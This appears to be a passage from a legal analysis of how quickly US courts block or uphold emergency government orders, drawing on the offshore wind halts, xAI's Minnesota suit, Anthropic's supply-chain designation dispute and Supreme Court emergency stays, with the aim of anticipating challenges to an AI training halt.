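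The judges could move this fast partly because they knew exactly when the harm would start, so a Sunday night deadline justified a Sunday morning hearing. It also helped that the legal arguments had been developing since early August, and that the apps were still working, so nobody needed to restart anything.

### The wind farms: rulings after the work had stopped

Five years later, Nichols again ruled against the government in one of the wind cases. He was no slower than his colleagues, but the order had taken effect on the day it was issued, so the project, Empire Wind, had already been idle for 24 days.

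Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, twice asked a trial court to block an order stopping its construction. The first order came on August 22, 2025, when the project was about 80% complete and its owners had invested about $5 billion. The company sued on September 4 and filed its motion the next day, asking for relief by September 22. Judge Lamberth held a hearing and granted the injunction on September 22, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*. Work had been stopped for 31 days, including the 13 days before the company sued.

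The second order, one of five issued on December 22, lasted 21 days. Revolution Wind filed on January 1, Lamberth set a hearing the next day, and he blocked the order on January 12. This was the fastest result in the December cases, even though Dominion had gone to court nine days before Revolution Wind. Lamberth already knew the project and had ruled against a similar order in September.

Minor delays in filing and scheduling slowed the other cases. Sunrise Wind sued on January 6, but the clerk's office held up the case because the complaint lacked the parties' full addresses. The company corrected this on January 7, and the court assigned a judge on January 8. Both sides then agreed on a timetable that led to a hearing on February 2, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Sunrise Wind LLC v. Burgum*. Lamberth ruled that day, after the project had been suspended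 for 42 days. Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, did not sue until January 15, according to the National Wildlife Federation (2026), and won its injunction on January 27, according to Mondaq.

In practice, the ruling on a preliminary injunction usually decides such a dispute. Sunrise's timetable for the final ruling ran until November 2026, eight months after the original 90 days would have ended. If a developer failed to get a preliminary injunction against a 90-day halt, the final judgment would matter to it mainly as a precedent.

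The government had stopped Empire Wind once before, in April 2025, and reversed that order without a court ruling after a widely reported deal with New York's governor over gas pipelines.

### xAI in Minnesota: a deadline that didn't help

An announced start date helps a company only if the company acts on it. Minnesota enacted a law against AI "nudification" on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. The law bars companies from letting people use AI to make realistic images that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. As a state law passed almost unanimously, it differs from an emergency federal order in most ways, but it did require an AI company to switch something off by a known date.

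Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok image tool, sued on July 27, arguing that the law restricts free speech. It asked for a TRO two days later, and Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. Frank's two-page *Order* (2026) said that a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate". Frank had asked the two sides to agree on a way to preserve the situation until he could hear the case properly, but they could not.

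Frank held a hearing on August 19 and refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. He again counted xAI's delay against it, writing that the company would have acted more quickly if it had really feared irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A judge can therefore deny this motion without considering the company's best argument.

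Frank also declined to block the law during the appeal, Miller reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026). But on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the court of appeals for that region, granted the injunction he had refused, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

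That makes it hard to say how much delay matters. In February 2026 the same appeals court had ruled against a Minnesota legislator who waited 16 months to seek an injunction against a law on election deepfakes. It held that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such a request needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In xAI's case the judges may have disagreed that the company had delayed, or thought its speech argument strong enough to outweigh the delay. The law xAI challenged was in force for 62 days. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI had told Frank's court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines.

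The wind companies waited between one and 24 days to sue, and all of them won injunctions. xAI waited 81 days and lost in the trial court. A developer would be wise to file within the first week.

### What the day counts suggest

The table shows the time from the day the government announced each restriction to the first ruling that granted or refused a block. It leaves out Walker's decision to convert Dominion's request, because in that decision he did not say whether the order should stand.

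| Restriction | Announced | Start date | First ruling | Days to first ruling | Days in force before a court blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat ban | Aug 6, 2020 | Sept 20, 2020 | Sept 19, 2020: blocked | 44 | 0 |
| TikTok download ban | Aug 6, 2020 | Sept 27, 2020, after a postponement | Sept 27, 2020: blocked | 52 | 0 |
| Revolution Wind, first order | Aug 22, 2025 | Same day | Sept 22, 2025: blocked | 31 | 31 |
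| Revolution Wind, second order | Dec 22, 2025 | Same day | Jan 12, 2026: blocked | 21 | 21 |
| Empire Wind | Dec 22, 2025 | Same day | Jan 15, 2026: blocked | 24 | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia (Dominion) | Dec 22, 2025 | Same day | Jan 16, 2026: blocked | 25 | 25 |
| Vineyard Wind | Dec 22, 2025 | Same day | Jan 27, 2026: blocked | 36 | 36 |
| Sunrise Wind | Dec 22, 2025 | Same day | Feb 2, 2026: blocked | 42 | 42 |
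| Minnesota nudification law | May 7, 2026 | Aug 1, 2026 | July 31, 2026: TRO refused | 85 | 62 |

Courts took longer to rule, counting from the announcement, when an order had a future start date. The extra time made no difference to WeChat and TikTok, because the restrictions weren't in force while the parties argued. The wind orders, however, kept work stopped throughout the argument.

A government that wants a halt to begin before any judge can intervene should make it effective on receipt. Even a poorly explained order would then probably hold for a few weeks. The six wind orders lasted 30 days on average, partly because the companies delayed. The judges took between 11 and 27 days to rule after the companies sued. If a developer sued the morning after a halt order and its judge worked at the same pace, it could expect a ruling between day 12 and day 28. The ruling could come sooner,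 since Beeler needed only a day once she had the final list of restrictions, but she had already been working on the case for weeks.

These numbers have an important bias because they describe orders that judges thought were probably unlawful, and the danger was interference with radar, which the military had already agreed to manage at some of the sites. If a judge believed that a model posed a serious and immediate threat, the judge would most likely not block the order, and the halt would continue until the government lifted it or a higher court stepped in.

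Acting at once also carries legal risk. Jones Day notes that the lack of notice concerned the judges in the wind cases. The government lost those cases because it gave too little reasoning, and an order written overnight tends to have the same problem. An agency could reduce this problem by sending the order first and a fuller explanation a few days later, although judges generally assess a decision on the reasons the agency had when it made it. Issuing a new order supported by a better record would be safer.

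Each wind injunction blocked a particular order, and Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the injunctions do not protect the projects from later orders with new reasons. The government stopped Revolution Wind a second time three months after losing in court, which brought the project's total lost work to 52 days. The second order stopped work for less time than the first. Lamberth blocked it 11 days after the company filed, compared with 18 days in September, and a judge would probably act even faster on a third order with similar grounds.

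## Which court hears the case

The five wind companies that received nearly identical orders in December 2025 sued in Washington, D.C., Virginia and Massachusetts, because federal law let each of them choose where to file. An AI developer would have a similar choice under only some statutes, so the law that officials cite in a halt order would help determine which court reviews it.

### Choosing a trial court

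Section 1391(e) of Title 28 governs where someone can sue a federal agency or official. A company can sue in the district where a defendant resides, which for most agencies is Washington, or in a district where a substantial part of the events took place. Unless the case is about land, it can also sue in the district that contains its main office.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the Northern District of California, so the federal court there is their obvious choice. The usual alternative is the federal court in Washington, D.C., because its judges often review agency decisions. A developer could also file in Texas if the order stopped work there. OpenAI, for example, uses a very large data centre in Abilene.

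The district also determines which court of appeals would hear an appeal: the Ninth Circuit for California, the Fifth for Texas and the D.C. Circuit for Washington. Trial judges must follow their own circuit's precedents, so a developer with a less certain case would do better in California, where courts use the looser "serious questions" test. Some Texas courthouses have only one or two judges, so a company that files there can come close to choosing its judge. Opponents of the Biden administration often sued there and often won, but judges who distrusted Biden's regulators might well defer to a Republican president on security.

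Government lawyers can ask the judge to move the case, and arguing over the request takes time. In March 2024, business groups sued in Fort Worth over a federal cap on credit card late fees. The city's chamber of commerce was one of the plaintiffs, but the case otherwise had little to do with Fort Worth. The judge, Mark Pittman, transferred it to Washington on March 28. The Fifth Circuit reversed the transfer eight days later, and Pittman blocked the rule on May 10, four days before its start date and 64 days after the groups had sued. The wait did little harm to the card companies because the cap wasn't yet in force, but a developer whose servers were already off would have lost nine weeks of operation.

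### Statutes that name the court

Companies have less choice of court, or none, when Congress has provided for direct review. For example, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies bar risky technology suppliers from government contracts. A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court can review the decision, as Judge Gregory Katsas explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

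Challenges under a single statute can go to different courts. A developer ordered to rearrange its work under the Defense Production Act would start its challenge in a trial court. But the Act's section on foreign investment lets the President block a deal that threatens national security, and challenges under that section can go only to the D.C. Circuit.

A company challenging an agency order covered by chapter 158 of Title 28 can petition either the circuit where it has its principal office or the D.C. Circuit. Firms subject to the same order could therefore file in different circuits. Under section 2112 of Title 28, if the agency receives petitions from at least two circuits within ten days of issuing the order, a national panel of judges picks one of those circuits at random and the others send their cases there.

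Each circuit with a petition is entered once in the draw, however many petitions it receives. If ten developers petition in the Ninth Circuit and one petitions in the Fifth, the two circuits have equal odds. A sympathetic customer could shift those odds by filing in a third circuit. For the 2021 vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, the draw came eleven days after the rule was published. Developers could get protection during such a wait, because any circuit that has a petition can suspend the order. The circuit chosen in the draw can then lift or extend the suspension.

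The Court of International Trade, in New York, has exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to tariffs and most import embargoes. Its jurisdiction doesn't cover export controls or an order to stop training. But if the government tried to cut off developers' supply of chips by blocking imports, the trade court might be the only place to sue. Congress excluded embargoes that protect public health or safety from the court's exclusive jurisdiction, so the parties could dispute whether a dangerous AI model counts as a threat to either.

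| Legal basis of the order | Where a challenge starts |
|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (priorities and allocations), export controls, most emergency economic powers | A federal trial court, with some choice of district |
| Defense Production Act (foreign investment) | D.C. Circuit only |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | D.C. Circuit only |
| Orders under chapter 158 | The company's home circuit or the D.C. Circuit, with a lottery if petitions reach more than one |
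| Tariffs and most import embargoes | Court of International Trade |

### One quarrel, two courts

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department shows what happens when the government relies on two statutes at once. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could keep training its models and selling them to most of its customers under the measures that followed, so none of them was a halt order. But the case involved a leading developer, an urgent security claim and a request for immediate relief, as a lawsuit over a halt order would.

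At 3:47pm Eastern time on Friday, February 27, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though some agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Neither man cited a statute, as Judge Rita Lin noted in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

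Agencies obeyed anyway. The office that manages the government's workforce blocked access to Claude that Friday, and the Treasury Department announced the following Monday that it was dropping Anthropic's products. But an agency can switch software without asking a court, so their speed is only weak evidence of how quickly a private firm would obey a social media post.

Anthropic received the legal paperwork later, on March 4, in two letters from Hegseth dated March 3. One cited section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 supply-chain Act. The other cited section 3252 of Title 10, an older law that covers only the military's own sensitive systems. The law firm Jones Walker explained that Anthropic therefore had to challenge the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, while its challenge to the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives went to a trial judge as an ordinary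 lawsuit.

Anthropic filed both cases on Monday, March 9, five days after the letters arrived. It chose its home court in San Francisco for the lawsuit and immediately asked for a preliminary injunction. In Washington, it filed an emergency request for a stay two days later, at 11:15pm, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

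### Lin blocks, the D.C. Circuit declines

Lin ruled on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She said the Department was free to stop using Claude and find another supplier, but the government had gone much further. She found that it was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also found that Anthropic was probably entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and that the Department had skipped steps that Congress required, such as considering milder measures. Her injunction blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation.

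The judge delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could go to the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed on April 2, the seventh day, but never asked for an emergency stay. If a judge delayed the effect of a ruling against a halt order in the same way, the developer's machines would stay off for another week after it won.

Anthropic wrote to the D.C. Circuit about new legal authorities on the evening of March 26, presumably to tell the judges about Lin's decision. On April 8, 30 days after Anthropic petitioned, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao still refused to suspend the section 4713 designation.

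In their order, the three D.C. Circuit judges took no position on whether the designation was lawful, which they said raised "novel and difficult questions". They decided the request by comparing the harms. Lin had treated the damage to Anthropic's free speech as serious in itself, but the D.C. Circuit judges saw no sign that the company had been silenced during the case, so they regarded its losses as mainly financial. They accepted that some of those losses were irreparable because Anthropic could not recover the money. But they gave more weight to the military's interest in choosing its own AI supplier during an active conflict.

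Anthropic's own statements weakened its claim of harm. On March 5, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them, and the judges quoted this when they assessed that claim. They also mentioned a message in which he told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the app store. A developer under a halt order would face the same conflict between reassuring customers and telling a court that it is in serious trouble. It would be less able to reassure them, though, if the order had taken its main product offline.

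The judges did agree to hurry. They set a briefing schedule that began two weeks later and scheduled oral argument for May 19.

### Which restrictions stayed in force

From April 2, the broad restrictions were blocked but the narrower one remained. Other federal agencies could use Claude again. But the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude from its systems. Its contractors could not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, though they could still use Claude for other customers.

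Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic had sounded much wider, but Justice Department lawyers retreated from it in the California case, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the directives did not stop military contractors from using Claude on other work. They added that under the section 3252 designation, a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Government lawyers often defend a narrower version of an order than officials announced, so a lawsuit can shrink the order before any judge rules.

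The President's directive had been in force for 34 days when Lin's injunction took effect. The section 4713 designation has no end date. According to Anthropic (2026), the notice kept it in force until the Secretary ended or changed it in writing.

| | Trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Both social media directives and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
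| Anthropic files | March 9 | March 9 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked, starting April 2 | April 8: stay refused |
| Days from filing to first ruling | 17 | 30 |
| Ruling on whether the measures were lawful | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the government |
| Days from filing to that ruling | 171 | 200 |

Direct review was slower at the emergency stage here, even though it skips a layer of courts. A single trial judge acted in a little over half the time the three appeals judges took, although the seven-day hold used up part of the difference. Direct review probably saves time over the whole case, because Lin's final ruling can still be appealed to the Ninth Circuit, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling can go only to the full court or the Supreme Court.

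### Two final answers

Lin held a summary judgment hearing on July 30 (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). Summary judgment is a final ruling made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

By then she had the government's internal records, which she called "slim". The whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated after the two social media posts. She also noticed that the government's account of the danger had changed. In mid-March an under secretary had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk of a sabotaged update. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a model once the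 military had installed it.

Lin decided to set aside Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation, and add a permanent injunction. The government asked her to delay the injunction for seven days, as she had in March. She refused this time because agencies had been complying with her earlier order for more than five months and still couldn't identify any harm from it.

Katsas and Rao sounded sceptical of Anthropic's case at the argument in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 they ruled for the government, and Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Department had good reason to see a risk in a model whose built-in restrictions had already blocked some requests from government users.

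The two rulings are partly consistent because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, while section 4713 covers that risk from "any person". An American company that argues with the Pentagon over a contract is clearly a person but probably not an adversary.

The two courts disagree on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, since the government had shown no urgency. Katsas held that the Department had done enough by telling the company promptly and then giving it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and hear the supplier afterwards when national security is urgent, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the timing of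 hearings would help any administration that wanted to issue a halt order overnight.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. A rehearing would not by itself suspend the designation, which had been in force for more than eight months by November 20.

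### Choosing the statute to choose the court

Citing two statutes split the case between two courts, which helped the government because Anthropic had to win in both to remove every restriction. There is no public evidence that Hegseth cited both statutes for that reason. The restriction that survived happened to be the narrower one. But if two halt orders under different statutes covered the same training run, either one would be enough to keep it stopped.

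Officials who plan ahead could go further and look for a statute that sends challenges only to a court they expect to be deferential. The 2018 supply-chain Act could also appeal to them because its review provision might leave the D.C. Circuit with no power to grant a stay. The government suggested this reading in the Anthropic case, but the judges refused the stay for other reasons and left the question open. If the government is right, a designation stays in force until the final ruling, which took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. By contrast, judges blocked each of the wind orders within 42 days.

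The D.C. Circuit may also leave an order in place after finding a mistake in it. Lin discussed cases involving an Iranian opposition group and the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, in which the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors and sent the designations back to the agency without cancelling them. A developer could win a case like that and still not be allowed to restart.

This strategy is limited because the government can't issue any order it likes under a convenient statute. The supply-chain Act covers what agencies and their contractors buy, so an order under it can end a developer's government business but can't stop a training run. The foreign-investment section of the Defense Production Act applies only when there is a foreign deal, and shutting down a model would be an unusual way to address concerns about an investor. Challenges to the powers that come closest to a real halt mostly go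 to ordinary trial courts, where the developer has some choice of judge.

Different plaintiffs can challenge the same order in different trial courts. One company usually can't bring the same claim in two of them, because the second judge would pause the case or send it to the first. If Commerce sent the same letter to five developers, they could sue in California, Washington and Texas on the same day, and their customers could sue elsewhere. In 2020, TikTok and people who made videos on it won in separate courts. Several suits give the challengers more chances to find a receptive judge, although a victory may now help only the companies that sued.

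### Days lost to arguments about jurisdiction

A dispute over the right court doesn't have to delay protection, because a judge can preserve the situation for a short time while deciding whether the court has jurisdiction. A court that lacks jurisdiction can often transfer the case instead of dismissing it. But doubt about jurisdiction gives a cautious judge a reason to wait, and a halt already in force continues in the meantime.

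The D.C. Circuit was also unsure whether it could hear Anthropic's case. The supply-chain Act lets it review "covered procurement actions", such as barring a supplier from a contract, and the judges were not sure that Hegseth's designation was one yet. In the April 8 order they told both sides to address the question in their briefs. This added no separate round of argument, but it meant Anthropic might argue for months in the only court open to it and then learn that it had filed too early.

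Most of the later delay came after the May hearing. The judges asked for more briefs two days later and received them on June 4. On June 3, the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and confirmed it. Anthropic then challenged the new decision in a second petition, which *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) described as protective. The company presumably wanted to avoid losing because it had challenged only the March decision. The court joined the two cases on June 24 and ordered another round of briefs, over Henderson's objection. The last brief arrived on August 3, 76 days after the hearing, and the ruling came 53 days after that.

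An agency could likewise confirm a halt order with better reasons halfway through the case, whether or not it meant to cause delay. The court would then probably want to hear from both sides again.

The worst outcome for a developer challenging the order is to win in the wrong court. A toy company won its case against the President's tariffs before a Washington trial judge, but nine months later, in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that it should have sued in the trade court. Developers can guard against this by filing in both possible courts on the first day, as Anthropic did.

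The delay hurts whichever side is losing when it starts, which in California was the government. Both sides agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Lin's preliminary injunction stayed in place for five months without review by a higher court.

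## Appeals and the Supreme Court's emergency docket

Government lawyers appealed Lin's preliminary injunction but never asked for an emergency stay. That was unusual, because since January 2025 they have asked the Supreme Court dozens of times to suspend rulings like hers. Whichever side loses in the trial court can ask for emergency relief, so courts can suspend and reinstate a halt order before any of them finally decides whether it is lawful.

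### Starting an appeal

The losing side can immediately appeal a judge's decision to grant or refuse a preliminary injunction. It usually can't appeal a temporary restraining order (TRO), because a TRO should expire before an appeal is worth hearing. In February 2025 the government asked the Supreme Court to lift a TRO that kept Hampton Dellinger in his job as head of the office that protects federal whistleblowers. The TRO had five days left, so the Justices put the request on hold until the order expired.

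Higher courts can treat a TRO as an injunction, though. The Supreme Court did so in April 2025 because a TRO made the Education Department pay out grant money that the government might never get back. The Court suspended that order nine days after the government applied, according to the case list in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis, 2026). *249. The Language of Supreme Court Stays* (Vladeck, 2026) describes how the Justices suspended another TRO on September 10, 2026, in a dispute over Missouri's congressional map. If a TRO let a developer put a dangerous model back online, the government would argue that the damage would be done well before the TRO expired, and an appeals court would probably agree to hear the appeal.

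The loser normally has to ask the trial judge for a stay first. Judges seldom suspend their own rulings for long, so this step mostly just adds a few hours or a day. The loser then files a motion in the court of appeals, which usually decides on written papers and can issue an administrative stay the same day.

### What the judges ask

The test for a stay pending appeal comes from *Nken v. Holder*, in which a man from Cameroon asked to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation. Judges consider four factors, according to FindLaw's summary: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the first two matter most.

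These questions are nearly the same as those in *Winter*, but now the losing party has to meet them. A developer that was denied an injunction has to show that the halt is causing it irreparable harm. If the developer won the injunction, the government has to show that the injunction is causing irreparable harm to the government or the public.

The government tends to have an easier time showing irreparable harm. The Supreme Court has moved towards treating any block on a federal policy as irreparable harm in itself, while a company has to prove its losses. The D.C. Circuit judges who refused Anthropic a stay in April described its losses as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

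The dispute over the new White House ballroom shows that the government may need little justification for a short stay. Judge Richard Leon had blocked construction above ground, but on August 21, 2026, Chief Justice Roberts issued a one-sentence administrative stay that let it continue. Law professor Steve Vladeck objected in *245. Irreparable Harm, "Administrative" Stays, and the White House Ballroom* (2026) that a temporary pause in construction causes nobody irreparable harm, since every building project has unplanned pauses. The Justices have never published criteria for their own administrative stays; Justice Barrett's 2024 opinion was about those issued by the courts of appeals.

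Vladeck's objection is a good one, but government lawyers could use it against a developer by pointing out that training runs also stop without warning, several times a day in Meta's case. The developer would have to answer that a halt lasts weeks, not minutes like those stops.

### From one Justice to nine

A party that loses in the court of appeals can apply to the Supreme Court through the circuit justice, who handles applications from that region. Elena Kagan handles those from California, and John Roberts handles those from Washington, D.C. The circuit justice usually asks the other side to respond, often within about a week, and can issue an administrative stay in the meantime.

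The circuit justice may then rule alone or refer the application to the full Court. A dispute as large as an AI halt would almost certainly go to all nine justices. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *A Reporter's Guide to Applications*, they confer privately, sometimes by phone or through their clerks, and five must agree to grant a stay, although four are enough to take a case for a full hearing. Once the full Court has acted, the applicant cannot ask again unless a new issue arises in the case.

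If a single Justice refuses, the applicant can ask another, but this rarely succeeds. Applicants tried it 32 times in the 2024–25 term and failed every time. Davis found only one success since 2000.

The Justices say they apply the *Nken* test too. Neil Gorsuch did so in *Labrador v. Poe*, a 2024 case about an Idaho law, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes. According to a SCOTUSblog explainer, the Justices also tend to ask whether at least four of them would want to hear the whole case eventually. A challenge to an emergency AI order would very likely meet that condition.

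Sometimes the Court grants a stay and takes the whole case at the same time. It did both on September 29, 2026, in *D.V.D.*, a case about deporting people to countries other than their own. The Justices gave no reasons for the stay but set argument for December 9, ten weeks later (Vladeck 2026, *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*). In *Trump v. CASA*, the Court heard argument on a group of stay applications before ruling on them. If the Court held a hearing on an order to halt AI development, the developer would wait longer for a ruling but get a fuller explanation.

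### How often the government wins, and how fast

*A Troubling Milestone* (Morales, 2026) reports a count of 32 emergency applications filed by the second Trump administration in 2025. The administration filed its 41st on September 28, 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations filed a combined eight in sixteen years. If the two Trump counts are compatible, the administration filed only about nine applications in the first nine months of 2026, far below its 2025 pace.

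The administration usually wins when it asks the Supreme Court for emergency relief. In the term that ended in October 2025, the Court granted it relief in 19 of the 21 cases that Davis could score clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026) cites another tracker, which counted differently and had the government ahead by 20 rulings to five as of December 23, 2025. Bannon (2026), in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*, also put the government's success rate at 80% in March 2026.

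Figures for the rest of 2026 are less complete. By Vladeck's count, the Court granted 21 applications from all sides in the 2025–26 term, down from 31 the year before. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, a table built from the Court's docket entries, lists seven federal government wins in 13 applications with 2025–26 docket numbers and five in the ten filed since. The table probably misses many government wins, so the sharp fall it suggests may not be real. It shows only ten wins in 22 applications for the year before 2025–26, when Davis found 19 in 21.

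The high win rate also doesn't mean that a halt order would have an 80% chance at the Supreme Court, because the Solicitor General, who represents the government there, chooses which losses to bring. At least one commentator cited by the Congressional Research Service thinks the administration has been very selective. For example, the administration never took Lin's injunction to the Court.

The median wait from application to ruling was 22 days in 2024–25, excluding death-penalty cases and refilings. The median for the government's own decided applications was 18 days, based on Davis's case list. Supreme Court Report gives a median of 14 days for 2025–26, but that figure includes requests that a single Justice turned down, many of them hopeless. Two to three weeks is a fair guess for a serious application.

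The time the Supreme Court takes to act on emergency applications varies widely. *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* concerned Venezuelan men in a Texas detention centre whom the government was about to deport under a wartime law from 1798. Their lawyers applied to the Supreme Court on Friday, April 18, 2025. Shortly before 1am on Saturday, the Justices ordered the government not to remove the men, without waiting for its response or for the court of appeals to rule. The Court extended this protection on May 16. It also held that the trial judge had in effect refused an injunction by not ruling for 14 hours and 28 minutes, so the men could appeal.

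*Trump v. Illinois* took much longer. On October 9, 2025, Judge April Perry issued a TRO against the deployment of National Guard troops in Illinois. The court of appeals kept the deployment blocked a week later, and the government applied to the Supreme Court for a stay on October 17. On October 29, the Justices asked for extra briefs on what "regular forces" means in the statute. They denied the stay on December 23, 67 days after the application. By then, Perry's TRO had lasted 75 days, with extensions.

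The Supreme Court acted overnight in the deportation case because a flight could have left before morning and made its ruling pointless. In the Illinois case, waiting only left the troops where they were. Delay at the Court helps whichever side the existing situation favors when the application is filed, which would be the government if no court had blocked the halt order.

Challengers who lost in the lower courts and ask the Justices to block a federal measure also have a poor record. Davis's list for 2024–25 shows only one such application granted, *A.A.R.P.* All nine applications against Environmental Protection Agency rules failed, and eight of them took between 79 and 85 days. Two more, from TikTok and from people who posted on it, led to a full hearing instead of an emergency ruling. A developer that asks the Supreme Court to let it turn its servers back on will probably wait more than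 18 days and be refused.

### The weight of an interim order

An emergency ruling formally decides only whether a measure applies while one case proceeds, but judges in other cases must take it into account. The Court made this clear in *Trump v. Boyle* on July 23, 2025. President Trump had fired three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and a trial judge had put them back in office. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Justices had let the President keep members of two labour boards out of office while they sued. Because the Court saw no real difference between the two cases, it suspended the judge's ruling 21 days after the government applied.

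The Justices wrote in *Boyle* that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". A trial judge may still find, after a full hearing, that the firings were unlawful, but must follow the balance the Court struck last time when deciding what happens in the meantime.

A month later, Gorsuch went further in a case about cancelled research grants. He criticised a trial judge for not following an earlier emergency order and wrote that the reasoning in such orders binds lower courts. Lower courts will find that rule difficult to apply when an order gives no reasoning. Before *Boyle*, lawyers had more room to argue about how much weight a stay carried. *The Precedential Effects of the Supreme Court's Emergency Stays* (McFadden and Kapoor, 2021), for instance, treats whether one Justice or the full Court acted as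 one of several factors.

If Commerce sent the same halt order to five developers, the first application to reach the Supreme Court could largely settle whether the order applies to all five while litigation continues. A lower-court judge could still distinguish a later case, for example because the order covered training and not public access, or because the second company's model was less capable. The developers would want the company with the most favorable facts to reach the Court first, but they can't control that because the government decides which of its losses to appeal.

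### Steel, 1952

In the oldest useful comparison, the President acted to keep factories running, not to halt them. Steelworkers planned to strike at midnight on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War. That evening President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home the same night. The executives obeyed under protest and stayed on to manage the mills for the government.

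Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused a temporary restraining order on April 9. The case then went to Judge David Pine, who held hearings on April 24 and 25 and blocked the seizure on April 29, three weeks after Truman's order. The union walked out at once.

Pine's injunction lasted about a day. He refused to suspend it, but on April 30 all nine judges of the court of appeals voted 5–4 to grant the government a stay. They gave both sides until the afternoon of May 2 to petition the Supreme Court, and both did. On May 3 the Justices took the case without waiting for the court of appeals to decide it. They kept the stay in place and barred the government from changing the workers' pay without the companies' agreement.

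The Court heard argument on May 12 and 13, and on June 2 it ruled 6–3 that Truman lacked the power to seize the mills. The decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is still the leading case on the limits of presidential power. The government had held the mills for nearly all of the 55 days between the seizure and the ruling. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

### The vaccine-or-test rule, 2021

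On November 5, 2021, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued an emergency rule requiring workers at companies with at least 100 employees, about 84 million people, to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule took legal effect that day, but employers had until December 6 to meet the first requirements and until January 4 to start testing.

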